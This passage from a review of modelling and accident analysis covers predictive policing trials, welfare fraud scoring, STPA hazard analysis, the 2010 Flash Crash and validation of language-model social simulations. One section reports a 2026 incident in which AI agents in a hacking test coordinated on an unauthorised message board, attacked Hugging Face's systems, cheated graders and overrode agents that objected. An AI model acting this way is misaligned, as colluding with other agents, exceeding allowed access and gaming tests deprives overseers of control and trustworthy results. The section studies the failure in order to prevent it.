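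Pruss objects to research that assumes, without evidence, that officials will rely on predictions uncritically. Other research supports her, at least for courts. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on criminal justice risk assessment, finds that such tools have a modest effect or none on pretrial and sentencing decisions. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?*, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) argue that the way courts have introduced pretrial tools has limited the tools' potential.

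In *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2025) connects judges' concern for the legitimacy of their decisions with why they use a risk score in some pretrial hearings and set it aside in others. A judge with this concern might cite a score that makes a decision look objective and ignore one that makes the court look unfair. The judge's use of scores would then change with public opinion about algorithms, even if she learned nothing new about their accuracy.

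There is less field evidence on newer AI systems. The 2026 study by Qadri, Denton and colleagues covers teams working with an AI agent at a single technology company. Because the agent acted on its own, these teams had to deal with what it had already done, whereas a judge can set a risk score aside.

### The Los Angeles policing trial

The simulations of Oakland predicted that an algorithm would direct patrols towards black neighbourhoods and then learn from what those patrols found. Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler tested part of this prediction in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), using arrests from a randomised trial in Los Angeles. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, which sold the software.

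The trial took place in three divisions of the city's police department. Each day, officers were randomly given a map of likely crime locations from either the algorithm or a human crime analyst. The racial and ethnic shares of arrests did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. In each division as a whole, arrests fell or stayed the same when officers used the algorithm. There were more arrests at the locations the algorithm picked, but there was also more crime there, and the arrest rate adjusted for crime was lower or unchanged.

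Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a year-to-year comparison, but the experiment tested only whether the algorithm's map led to a different racial mix of arrests than the analyst's map did. If both maps sent officers disproportionately to the same minority neighbourhoods, the mix would be the same and the disparity would remain.

The trial bears on the first step of the feedback loop, in which the algorithm changes where police go and whom they arrest. The later steps, in which the software learns from the changed records, take longer. Switching maps from day to day cannot isolate these later steps, because crimes that officers found on an algorithm day entered the same records that the analyst used the next morning. To test the long-run loop, a police force would have to keep each district on one method for years and keep the districts' data separate.

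The Los Angeles result is compatible with a runaway feedback loop in drug enforcement, because the trial concerned burglary and car crime. Victims often report these crimes themselves, and such reports weaken the loop in the urn model. The Oakland simulation used drug crime, which police mostly find by looking for it.

An earlier analysis of the trial, *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* by Mohler and colleagues (2015), provides some evidence on deterrence, which the policing simulations left out. Patrols guided by the algorithm reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, while patrols guided by analysts had no significant effect. Whether an effect of this size could stop a runaway feedback loop depends on how many more crimes the extra patrols uncover.

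### What the records leave out

An agency that adopts an algorithm everywhere at once can be compared only with its own past, and other things change too. In Allegheny County, the reporting law changed and a new state hotline was introduced close to the tool's launch. Virginia's ineligible offenders offer a better comparison, as long as nothing else affected only one of the groups. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studies child protection screening in a large American county. A technical constraint in the county's case management system made access to the risk model vary almost at random, so the study can compare decisions made with and without the model under the same laws.

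A harder problem is that the agency sees outcomes only for the cases it investigates. If a supervisor overrides a flag and nobody visits the family, nobody learns whether an investigation would have led to the child's removal from home. Suppose a tool flags 100 referrals, staff investigate 75, and 30 of those investigations lead to a child's removal. Had staff investigated all 100, the number of removals could have been anywhere from 30 to 55. The agency therefore cannot tell from these records whether staff were right not to investigate the other 25.

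Some of the missing cases reappear in later referrals. Before Allegheny County had the tool, 53% of the children whose referrals the county screened out were referred again within two years. Chouldechova and colleagues report that their models seemed to work well for children whom the county screened out but investigated soon afterwards, following a new referral. But families who were reported again may differ from those who were not.

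Recorded outcomes can also be poor measures of what the agency cares about. A child's removal from home is a decision by the authorities and only an indirect sign of abuse. In Virginia, 12–16% of nonviolent offenders were convicted of a new felony within three years, but 33–40% were charged with one, so the measured reoffending rate more than doubles when charges are counted instead of convictions. Offenders who spent those years in prison had little chance to be charged with or convicted of a new felony.

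The studies also come from a few places that may not be typical. Allegheny County had an unusually complete set of linked records, which its staff could use to check the score. The county also told researchers about its software fault, a disclosure that De-Arteaga and colleagues call uncommon. An agency that finds such a fault but does not disclose it never appears in the research literature, and its staff may have had no other records to check the score against.

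## Accident investigations and system safety analysis

An accident investigation can start from a single bad outcome, whereas a simulation needs a rule for how people behave and a field study needs enough cases to compare. Investigators reconstruct what happened, then ask who or what should have prevented it and why that did not work. System safety analysts ask who or what should prevent an accident, and how that could fail, before one has happened.

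### Safety as a control problem

Older methods treat an accident as a chain of events that starts with a broken part or a human mistake. MIT engineer Nancy Leveson proposed an alternative, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004). Two of her objections to event chains, according to Psych Safety's summary of the paper, are that investigators choose where to stop tracing back and that a chain can miss accidents in which every component worked as designed.

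In STAMP, an accident happens when a system does not enforce a constraint on its behaviour, such as "no accusation without evidence". A controller, which can be a person, an organisation or a program, acts on a process and receives feedback about it. Many accidents happen because the controller's picture of the process, called its process model, is wrong.

Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, gives the example of a spacecraft lander whose legs vibrated as they unfolded, falsely signalling to the computer that the craft had landed. The computer switched off the thrusters while the lander was still in the air, and it crashed. An engineer who multiplied the failure rates of the parts would have missed this danger, because no part had failed. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson argues that fault trees and other standard tools rest on assumptions about accident causes that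 are no longer complete.

Aviation provides evidence that automated systems can also interfere with each other. Woods (2025), in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, summarises a re-analysis of 18 aviation incidents and accidents by Rayo and colleagues. In some, one automated system compensated for another's misbehaviour and hid it from the crew, or put the aircraft in a state that was harder to recover from.

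### A hazard analysis of the welfare agency

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) applies STAMP before an accident, and a companion method called CAST applies it afterwards. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists STPA's four steps as defining the purpose, modelling the control structure, identifying unsafe control actions and identifying loss scenarios. The invented welfare agency with a fixed fraud score can serve as an example.

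The analysts start with the losses they want to prevent, such as an honest claimant losing her income. They then name the hazards, which are system states that could lead to such a loss. One hazard is that the agency accuses someone with only the score as evidence.

Next the analysts draw who controls what and where feedback goes. The manager sets targets for caseworkers, who use the score to help decide whether to accuse claimants. The score's supplier can change the rule. The manager sees how many flagged cases the caseworkers closed, but the results of appeals go only to the legal department.

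The third step is to ask how each control action could be unsafe. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, distinguishes four ways, which for the caseworker's decisions might look like this:

| What goes wrong | Example at the agency |
|---|---|
| A necessary action is missing | The caseworker does not withdraw an accusation when new evidence clears the claimant |
| An action is unsafe | She accuses a claimant only because the score flagged the claim |
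| An action comes too early or too late | She accuses the claimant before the claimant's documents arrive |
| An action stops too soon or lasts too long | She keeps payments suspended after clearing the claimant |

Finally, the analysts ask why someone might act this way. Suppose 80% of flags were correct when the agency introduced the score. Two years later, a new benefit brings in honest claimants with irregular incomes, whom the score often flags, and only 60% of flags are correct. The scoring rule is the same, but the caseworkers' process model is out of date. Appeal results would reveal this, but the caseworkers never see them. The manager doesn't notice either, because a wrongful accusation closes a case just as a correct one does.

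The analysis produces two constraints the agency can adopt. Every accusation must rest on some evidence that did not come from the score, and the legal department must send appeal results to caseworkers and their manager. The analysts did not need to know how quickly caseworkers lose trust after a false alarm to derive these constraints.

*Beyond Normal Accidents* argues that a thorough hazard analysis can prevent whole classes of accidents even when nobody can predict every scenario. For example, a rule requiring independent evidence protects claimants whether the score is out of date or someone has entered the wrong income.

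### Drift towards unsafe practice

A constraint that works at first can weaken over time. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described how in his 1997 paper *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*. In his model, work takes place within three boundaries, beyond which lie financial failure, an unacceptable workload and accidents. Managers cut costs to avoid financial failure, and staff save effort to keep their workload acceptable. Both pressures move work towards the accident boundary, which people often cannot see until they have crossed it.

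Suppose caseworkers take an hour to check a file before accusing anyone. If they cut this time by 10% every quarter, the check takes 26 minutes after two years. Nobody decided to halve the time, and each cut seemed safe because nothing had gone wrong after the one before.

Rasmussen looked for the causes of accidents at every level, from front-line staff to regulators and government. *Development of Rasmussen's risk management framework for analysing multi-level sociotechnical influences* (2022) describes his AcciMap method, which charts the decisions at each level that shaped an accident. He wanted decision-makers to see the side effects of their choices on others and the boundary of safe performance, so that they could adapt without crossing it.

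Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, describe a similar drift among people who use AI. Their reliance grows with every satisfactory answer, while serious errors may be too rare to correct it. If a system makes a serious error once in 500 cases, a reviewer who reads ten cases a day will see one about every ten weeks. Frequent false alarms led to disuse in the earlier caseworker model, whereas rare errors can allow reliance to grow. The paper is a perspective piece without new data, so it does not show how common this drift is.

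*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies lessons from past disasters to AI. It identifies six recurring problems: poor perception of risk, bad incentives, constant rushing, suppression of bad news, the belief that safe components make a safe system, and pushing responsibility onto operators. For example, an internal stress test at Silicon Valley Bank showed that rising interest rates would endanger its bonds. The bank's risk staff responded by changing the assumptions in their model. About two and a half years later, rates had risen, and losses on bond sales triggered the run that destroyed the bank.

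Their example of pushing responsibility onto operators is the charging of the safety driver in an Uber test car that killed a cyclist in 2018, after the automated system failed to recognise the victim. An agency could similarly blame a caseworker for approving a bad flag when she had neither the time nor the information to check it.

Kroll and colleagues use Chernobyl to show that a disaster can happen without a failed component, but they also write that the Soviet nuclear industry ignored design flaws. Chernobyl is therefore better evidence for the claim that a part can meet a bad specification than for the claim that well-designed parts can combine into a disaster.

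### The Flash Crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published a joint report that September, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. They traced the fall to a sale of 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The seller used a program set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

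High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought some of the contracts and soon tried to sell them. Few other buyers were left, so they traded contracts back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half the total volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings.

This trading made the selling program speed up. If volume rises from 20,000 to 60,000 contracts a minute, a program that sells 9% of volume increases its sales from 1,800 to 5,400 a minute, even if nobody new wants to hold the contracts. As prices fell, other traders paused their systems or withdrew, leaving even fewer buyers. The exchange then halted futures trading for five seconds, and futures prices began to recover.

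In STAMP's terms, the program had no constraint on price, and it used trading volume as feedback about how much the market could absorb. It finished selling in about 20 minutes, whereas the seller's earlier sale of a similar quantity, using methods that took account of price and time, had taken more than five hours.

Others dispute how much this sale explains. CME Group, which runs the futures market, replied that more than half of it took place while prices were rising again. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change how they traded when prices fell. If so, their usual rules were enough to amplify the selling, and the main adaptation came from traders who withdrew. In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader whom the 2010 account had not named, with placing large orders that he intended to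 cancel, and alleged that he had contributed to the crash. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and market manipulation.

### The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face began with an internal test at OpenAI. The company was running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether agents can exploit flaws in software. It intended the agents to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

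Impossible tasks led the agents to communicate with each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. One agent with an impossible task asked for help, and 53 agents posted 1,188 messages within three hours.

The agents then divided up the work. One agent, which could run much longer than most, became a coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originally came from it. Agents used words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid disrupting one another, and some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group.

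Much of this effort rested on the agents' mistaken belief that the grader would check how they had found their answers. They could already produce the answers by cheating, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the grader. OpenAI's version did not check how answers were found, so the attack could not have improved their scores. The test gave the agents no feedback that would have corrected their process model.

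After an agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's systems, participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to more than 90%. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated because an action seemed unauthorised. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. Some agents refused to take part but, as in the controlled tests of AI teams, their objections did not stop the group.

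OpenAI's staff had seen earlier signs of trouble, which the OpenAI technical report sets out:

| Date in 2026 | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to the test and its message board; on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
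| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders fixed the weaknesses they had found |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| 8 July | Agents created a new message board |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led OpenAI to connect its agents with the attack |

The leaders who handled the July outage did not understand why the message board mattered, although other staff had seen agents using it. The repair erased the board but left the impossible tasks in the test, and agents had a new board a day after the test resumed. An analyst using STAMP would focus on the missing feedback between teams and on who had the authority to stop a test.

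OpenAI had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitor in its investigation.

For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause an activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This fits an argument by Kroll and colleagues that an organisation has to agree beforehand to treat a concern as decisive, as well as permit people to raise it. It is unclear whether the 27 June alert would have counted as severe.

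The outside investigation had a narrow scope. OpenAI set the dates, and the investigation did not cover the company's response, so the account of what staff missed comes from OpenAI itself. Wijk and colleagues could not run the main model involved. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although that model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. They warn that it often adopted the perspective of the agents it was reviewing.

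They were also not asked how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for using forbidden methods, which may have made the attack more likely. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to check whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs.

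### Control analysis and simulation

An analyst can find a missing constraint without knowing any numbers. She can see that the selling program in the 2010 flash crash had no price limit, or that caseworkers never learn the results of appeals. But a modeller who simulates the caseworkers' agency has to specify how they react to false alarms, and a wrong guess can produce a tipping point in the model that the real agency doesn't have.

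But STPA does not estimate how large a problem is or how soon it will appear. A market simulation could vary the size and speed of the sale to estimate when buyers run out. A simulation of the message board could test whether a 30-minute rule is fast enough when 53 agents can gather in three hours. The result would depend on assumptions about how agents find and reply to messages.

A control diagram can also go out of date. Before the attack, an analyst would probably have drawn OpenAI's agents as separate, with no coordinator among them. *Development of Rasmussen's risk management framework* raises a related concern that a later method based on STAMP seems to assume analysts can specify goals and control actions in advance. An STPA analyst could reply that she only has to ask what happens if the isolation fails. She could then require someone to stop any test in which agents communicate,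 without predicting how they would communicate.

The methods can be combined. The analyst lists the interactions that could cause harm, and the modeller simulates those whose size or timing would affect the decision. At the agency, sending appeal results to caseworkers costs so little that it can be done without simulating it first. Hiring staff to check every flag is expensive, so it is worth using a simulation to estimate how many wrongful accusations this would prevent.

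### Hindsight, selection and causes that cannot be re-run

The alert of 27 June looks like an obvious warning because readers know what followed. To judge the decision to continue, they would need to know how many similar alerts had been harmless. If only one in 500 precedes a serious incident, stopping for every alert means 499 needless interruptions per serious incident. That could still be worthwhile, but a case report about one incident does not include the number of harmless alerts.

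Investigators also mostly study systems that failed. Kroll and colleagues say that the preconditions of disaster are widespread in the information technology sector. If so, many firms have them without suffering a disaster, and their presence before an accident is weak evidence that they caused it. The 18 aviation cases also do not show how often the same interactions between automated systems ended safely. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed attacks by their models on real systems during testing, but nobody can calculate the risk per test without a count of uneventful tests.

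Nobody can repeat 6 May 2010 without the large sale to see whether prices would still have collapsed. AI agents are a partial exception, because a developer can run the same model again under different conditions. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. This is stronger causal evidence than a reconstruction provides, but it covers only the agents, because OpenAI cannot rerun 27 June with the same on-call staff and a different rule about when to stop.

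## Testing the models against data

Before applying a simulation's results to a real agency, a modeller has to check the model in three ways. Verification tests whether the program does what the modeller intended. Calibration sets the model's unknown quantities so that its output fits observed data. Validation compares the model with evidence that the modeller did not use to fit it.

Suppose the welfare agency's fraud score flags fewer claims every month, and a modeller thinks claimants are reacting to it. To verify her program, she can switch off the reactions and confirm that the number of flags stays constant. To calibrate it, she adjusts how many claimants react until the simulated number of flags matches last year's. To validate it, she could use it to predict what happened at an office that started using the score later.

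Agent-based models need careful verification. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reports that attempts to replicate such models almost always failed, and that some published findings turned out to be the result of software bugs.

How accurate a model must be depends on its use. Larooij and Törnberg adopt Robert Sargent's standard of operational validity, which requires a model's output to be accurate enough for its purpose under the conditions in which people will use it. An agency can use a forecast of appeals that is wrong by 20% to decide whether it needs five appeal officers or fifty, but not whether it needs five or six.

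### One time series, two explanations

A model can fit the data well and still be wrong about the cause, because different mechanisms can reproduce the same data (equifinality).

Suppose that 1,000 people renew their claims at the agency every month, and the score flags 160 of them because their incomes are irregular. Over four months the number of flags falls to 85, although the scoring rule has not changed. Either of two explanations could account for the fall. Perhaps 80 of the 160 are willing to report their income as equal monthly amounts, which the score does not flag, and each month half of those among the 80 who have not yet heard of this method hear of it and use it. Or perhaps the same 80 would rather give up the benefit than face an investigation, and news of the investigations spreads at the same speed.

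| Month | Flags under either explanation | All claims if people change their forms | All claims if people give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 120 | 1,000 | 960 |
| 2 | 100 | 1,000 | 940 |
| 3 | 90 | 1,000 | 930 |
| 4 | 85 | 1,000 | 925 |

No statistical test on the flags alone can separate the two explanations, but they have different policy implications. Taking income figures directly from employers would return the number of flags to 160 if people had changed their forms, but leave it near 80 if they had given up. Honest people who gave up have also lost money they had a right to, even though a report that counts only wrongful accusations would show an improvement.

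### Pattern-oriented modelling

The column of total claims distinguishes between the two explanations. Pattern-oriented modelling makes this kind of comparison systematic. *Post-Hoc Pattern-Oriented Testing and Tuning of an Existing Large Model* (Topping, Dalkvist and Grimm, 2012) describes it as using several patterns, observed at different scales and levels, to choose a model's structure, test its rules and calibrate it. A wrong rule may reproduce one pattern by accident, but it is less likely to reproduce several.

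At the agency, the modeller would proceed as follows:

1. She lists patterns in the records at different levels, such as monthly flags, total claims, and changes in the incomes that individual claimants report.
2. She writes rival rules for how claimants behave, including a null rule under which they do not react at all.
3. She runs the model with each rule and discards any rule that misses a pattern by more than a margin she set beforehand.
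4. She calibrates the surviving versions and tests them on patterns she has not used yet.

Ecologists developed the method and have applied it to policy. *Modelling Skylarks (Alauda arvensis) to Predict Impacts of Changes in Land Management* (Topping, Odderskær and Kahlert, 2013) tested a model of skylarks on Danish farmland against 13 years of field data on the birds' distribution and density, breeding success and seasonal changes in the number of territories. An agency that has used a score for two years has much less data. Claimants may also respond to news of a policy before it takes effect, whereas skylarks respond to a farm policy only through the fields it changes.

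### Approximate Bayesian computation

The modeller may also want to know which parameter values are plausible and how uncertain they are. Standard statistical methods need a formula for the probability of the observed data given the parameters, but few agent-based models have one. Approximate Bayesian computation uses repeated simulation instead.

The modeller first states a prior, a range of values she considers possible before seeing the data. She draws a set of values θ from it, runs the model, and reduces the output to a few summary statistics S, such as monthly totals. She keeps θ if

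distance between S(simulated data) and S(observed data) ≤ ε

and otherwise discards it. After many draws, the values she has kept approximate the posterior, which is the range of plausible values given the data. *Approximate Bayesian Computation* explains that the tolerance ε usually has to be above zero because a simulation with random events almost never reproduces the data exactly.

In the example, let w be the number of people who would use the trick with the form and q the number who would quit. After t months,

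flags = 160 − (w + q)(1 − 0.5^t)

total claims = 1,000 − q(1 − 0.5^t)

Suppose the flags fell as in the table, and total claims fell to 976, 964, 958 and then 955, between the totals expected under the two explanations. The modeller draws w and q at random between 0 and 80, and keeps a pair if the flags it produces are within five of the observed flags on average. About 16% of pairs pass, and they include every split from no quitters to 80. These pairs show equifinality, because the flags depend only on the sum of w and q. If she also requires total claims to be within five on average, about 3% of pairs pass, all with between 41 and 55 quitters. The data were generated with w = 32 and q = 48.

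Choosing ε is partly arbitrary. *The impact of experimental design choices on parameter inference* avoids the choice by keeping the closest 1% of runs. This method keeps 1% of runs even when all of them are far from the data, so a modeller who uses it still has to check that the runs she kept resemble the real agency.

Each additional unknown increases the number of trials the method needs. If six quantities each have to fall in the right tenth of their range, only one draw in a million succeeds. *Catch my drift?*, which explains the method for cancer research, gives the typical number of trials as millions to billions.

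### What an organisation has to record

An agency that keeps only monthly flags cannot supply the data either method needs. The modeller needs linked records that let her follow a claim from flag to appeal, and records of people who withdrew or never renewed. She also needs dated versions of the scoring rule and the office's guidance, or she may mistake a software update for a change in behaviour.

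Other causes can produce the same pattern. If more people found jobs, total claims could fall by 45 without anyone fearing an investigation. Figures for a similar benefit that does not use the score would help to rule this out.

A model that fits every past record can still fail when policy changes. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships in past data partly reflect the policies then in force, so they may not hold under a new one. Once the agency gets income figures from employers, some claimants might ask to be paid in cash. The old records cannot show how many, because claimants had no reason to do this before. Simulated people who learn by reinforcement can adapt to the new rule, but only to increase the reward the modeller chose for them.

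The usual safeguard is to fit the model to most of the data and test it on the rest. If the modeller holds back data from the last two months under the same policy, she tests whether the model can continue a trend. She would learn more by calibrating the model on data from before one office redesigned its form and then predicting what claimants did afterwards.

### Language models in place of people

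Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies in which language models simulated people interacting with one another. Fifteen relied solely on subjective validation, mostly by judging that the agents were believable or that the results resembled familiar social patterns. Twenty-two, including those fifteen, used subjective validation as their only main technique. The judges were often the researchers or online workers, and some studies used a language model to judge whether the output seemed human.

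Believability is weak evidence that a simulated person behaves realistically, because language models are good at producing plausible text. A simulated caseworker might write a convincing email about her frustration with false alarms and still respond to those alarms quite differently from a real caseworker. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends hiding the agents' explanations from evaluators and showing them only what the agents did, such as how they voted or spent their time.

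Comparing a model with real data helps only if the data concern the behaviour that drives the result. Larooij and Törnberg give the example of researchers who simulate social media to test a platform's algorithm, but check whether the simulated posts read like real ones. The researchers should instead check when users react to one another, since that determines what the algorithm does.

In *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test by giving small language models up to 29 of a real user's past replies and having them predict the next one. The models predicted better from past replies than from a written biography of the user. Further training on such data improved predictions in English. In Luxembourgish, it made the replies more realistic in length but further from the real ones in meaning. If the advantage of past replies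 over biographies carries over to offices, an agency that wants to model its caseworkers would need records of each one's decisions, because a job description and a personality profile would be a poor substitute.

### Too many average people

*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models tend to act as an "average persona". Training rewards a model for predicting common text, so unusual responses become rarer than they are among people. Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 influential studies from 2023 to 2025. Fourteen compared the simulated agents with people. All fourteen checked average behaviour, but only nine also checked how much behaviour varied. Seven of those nine found less variation among the agents than among people.

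In one of these studies, players tried to guess two thirds of the average guess. Like people, GPT-4 often chose 33, 50 and 66, but it chose the numbers in between far less often than they did.

Too little variation can reverse the result of a simulation even if the average is right. In the sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold model, each person joins in once enough others have. Suppose ten caseworkers each stop using the score once a certain number of colleagues have stopped, and these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The first stops unprompted, which is enough for the second, and eventually all ten stop. Their average threshold is 4.5. If five simulated caseworkers have a threshold of 4 and five have a threshold of 5, the average is the same but nobody stops.

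Giving each agent a different biography does not guarantee different behaviour. Taillandier and colleagues propose measuring whether agents become more alike during a run:

homogenisation = 1 − (current variance ÷ initial variance)

If the variance of the agents' opinions falls from 0.04 to 0.01, the index is 0.75. Real colleagues also influence one another, so a high value indicates a problem only if the opinions of people in the same situation stay more varied than the agents' opinions.

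### Wording and model version

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how much a simulation's results depend on details that modellers rarely report. Two agents played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers gave both the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise their payoff, and varied whether it was written as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. With GPT-5.2, agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often when the persona was a bulleted list than when it was a paragraph. A modeller who used a paragraph would therefore have seen cooperation in at least 76% of choices, and one who used bullets in at most 24%.

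The size of the effect varied widely between models:

| Language model | Largest reported gap in cooperation between persona formats |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 77 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 76 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 36 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | about 1 point |

Each condition had 30 runs, so the GPT-5.2 gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Changing how the agents saw the game's history had only small effects, but a modeller could not have known in advance which detail would matter. DeepSeek's stability does not show that it behaves like a person, because it could consistently differ from people.

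A new version of a model can also change the results. Wu and colleagues describe research in which Llama 2 was far more cooperative than people in the prisoner's dilemma, while Llama 3 was more exploitative. They cite a 2024 study by Bisbee and colleagues in which the same prompt to ChatGPT produced different distributions of survey answers at different times. If a company withdraws a model from its service, nobody outside the company can repeat the simulation.

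### Robustness audits

Ye and colleagues propose that researchers audit a simulation before drawing conclusions from it, with stronger audits for stronger claims. An audit varies the wording and format of the prompts and the design of the simulation, including the language model, the agents' memory and who interacts with whom.

In a second experiment, 100 agents discussed AI regulation on a simulated social network. When the researchers placed like-minded agents slightly closer together, the share of interactions between them rose from 46% to 54%. Real networks also differ in how close like-minded people are, so this change limits which networks a claim applies to but does not count against the simulation. A result that depends on the use of bullet points, by contrast, is an artefact of the simulation.

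Taillandier and colleagues also propose a test of whether conversations between agents affect the overall result. The modeller replaces the language models with simple agents that never interact, but make each choice as often as the language models did. If the overall result stays the same, the conversations do not help explain it. The team has not yet tried this test or their homogenisation index on a simulation.

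Simulations that use language models are expensive to audit. Larooij and Törnberg report that most studies in their review relied on a single run, and that none did an adequate sensitivity analysis. Wu and colleagues are more positive, since 20 of the 21 studies they reviewed varied at least one factor, but nine of those 20 varied only one. The cost of running language models also makes it impractical to calibrate these simulations with approximate Bayesian computation, which may require millions of trials.

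In response to the objection that all empirical methods are sensitive to researchers' choices, Ye and colleagues agree and point out that other fields have developed standard checks for this reason. They also accept that a simulation which passes an audit may still be weaker evidence than a study of people.

### The case for simulated people

Defenders argue that language models can make up for a weakness of hand-written rules, which leave out most of how people reason, remember and persuade. The models also let researchers explore situations that would be too expensive or harmful to create with real people. Wu and colleagues cite Anthis and colleagues, who consider the method promising if researchers can manage its problems with diversity and bias.

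In the best-known supporting study, published in 2023, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of thousands of real survey respondents, and its answers reproduced many of the links between demographics, attitudes and voting. Bisbee and colleagues later found that ChatGPT's answers matched average opinions but varied too little, and that regressions on them sometimes led to the opposite conclusion from regressions on the real survey data. The two findings are compatible, because a model can reproduce some relationships in a population and distort others.

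Critics of the method also accept some uses. Wu and colleagues think simulations can reveal qualitative patterns in groups even when the simulated individuals vary too little. Taillandier and colleagues consider language models well suited to training games, where the user needs a plausible conversation, and acceptable for generating hypotheses if the result holds when the wording and model change. They would allow language models to be used for explaining causes only inside a model whose other rules are explicit.

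*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which language models play the strategy teams of six AI companies, along with funders and a regulator, while 51 groups of consumers follow fixed rules. The researchers can also replace the language models with simple rules, which makes it practical to run the simulation many times. In the simulation, keeping a benchmark's questions and scoring weights private usually narrowed the gap between test scores and user satisfaction, but widened it for a few benchmarks. The researchers present this as a hypothesis for others to test.

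### How much proof each use needs

Some models, such as Schelling's model of segregation, are used only to show that a mechanism could produce a pattern. They do not need data from a particular city or agency, but the modeller still has to verify the program, describe it fully and report which assumptions the result depends on. If the simulation uses language models, she should also show that the result does not depend on one prompt, one set of random draws or one language model. To claim that the mechanism explains what happened at a real agency, she also has to show that rival mechanisms fit the evidence less well.

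A model used to rank interventions can get the exact numbers wrong as long as it gets the order right. The order should hold in every version of the model that fits the data. Suppose the welfare agency can either send reassuring letters, which would bring back half the people who quit, or hire an adviser, who would bring back ten people. Letters are better if more than 20 people quit. This is true for about three quarters of the pairs of w and q that fit the flags alone, and for all the pairs that also fit total claims. The agency would still have to check that letters bring back half the people who quit, for example by first sending them to a random group of former claimants.

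Forecasting a specific, real system requires the strongest evidence. The modeller has to publish forecasts before the outcomes are known, and they should beat a simple rule such as "the same as last month". If she gives 90% ranges, about nine in ten outcomes should fall inside them. The outcomes tested should include some from after a change of policy. A test on past events is especially weak for a language model, whose training data may describe them. Taillandier and colleagues consider it unsupported at present to make precise forecasts using language models without explicit rules.

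The modeller should also state which policy each forecast assumes, because acting on a forecast can change the outcome. If the model predicts that 48 people will quit and the agency sends letters in time to keep half of them, the forecast will look 24 people too high, even if all 48 would have quit without the letters.

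## Using the models to diagnose failures and monitor a running system

A tested model can help an agency find out why its results have got worse, or monitor its work as new cases arrive. For both uses, the modeller compares simulated offices with real records, and her answer is limited by the list of explanations she started with.

### A procedure for diagnosis

Osoba and colleagues do not set out a procedure for diagnosis, but the methods in the earlier sections suggest one:

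1. State the value at stake and how to measure it.
2. Map the decision pipeline that leads to the outcome.
3. List rival mechanisms that could explain what went wrong.
4. Simulate the trace each mechanism would leave in the records.
5. Compare these traces with the real records.
6. If several mechanisms still fit, choose the observation or trial whose predicted result differs most between them.

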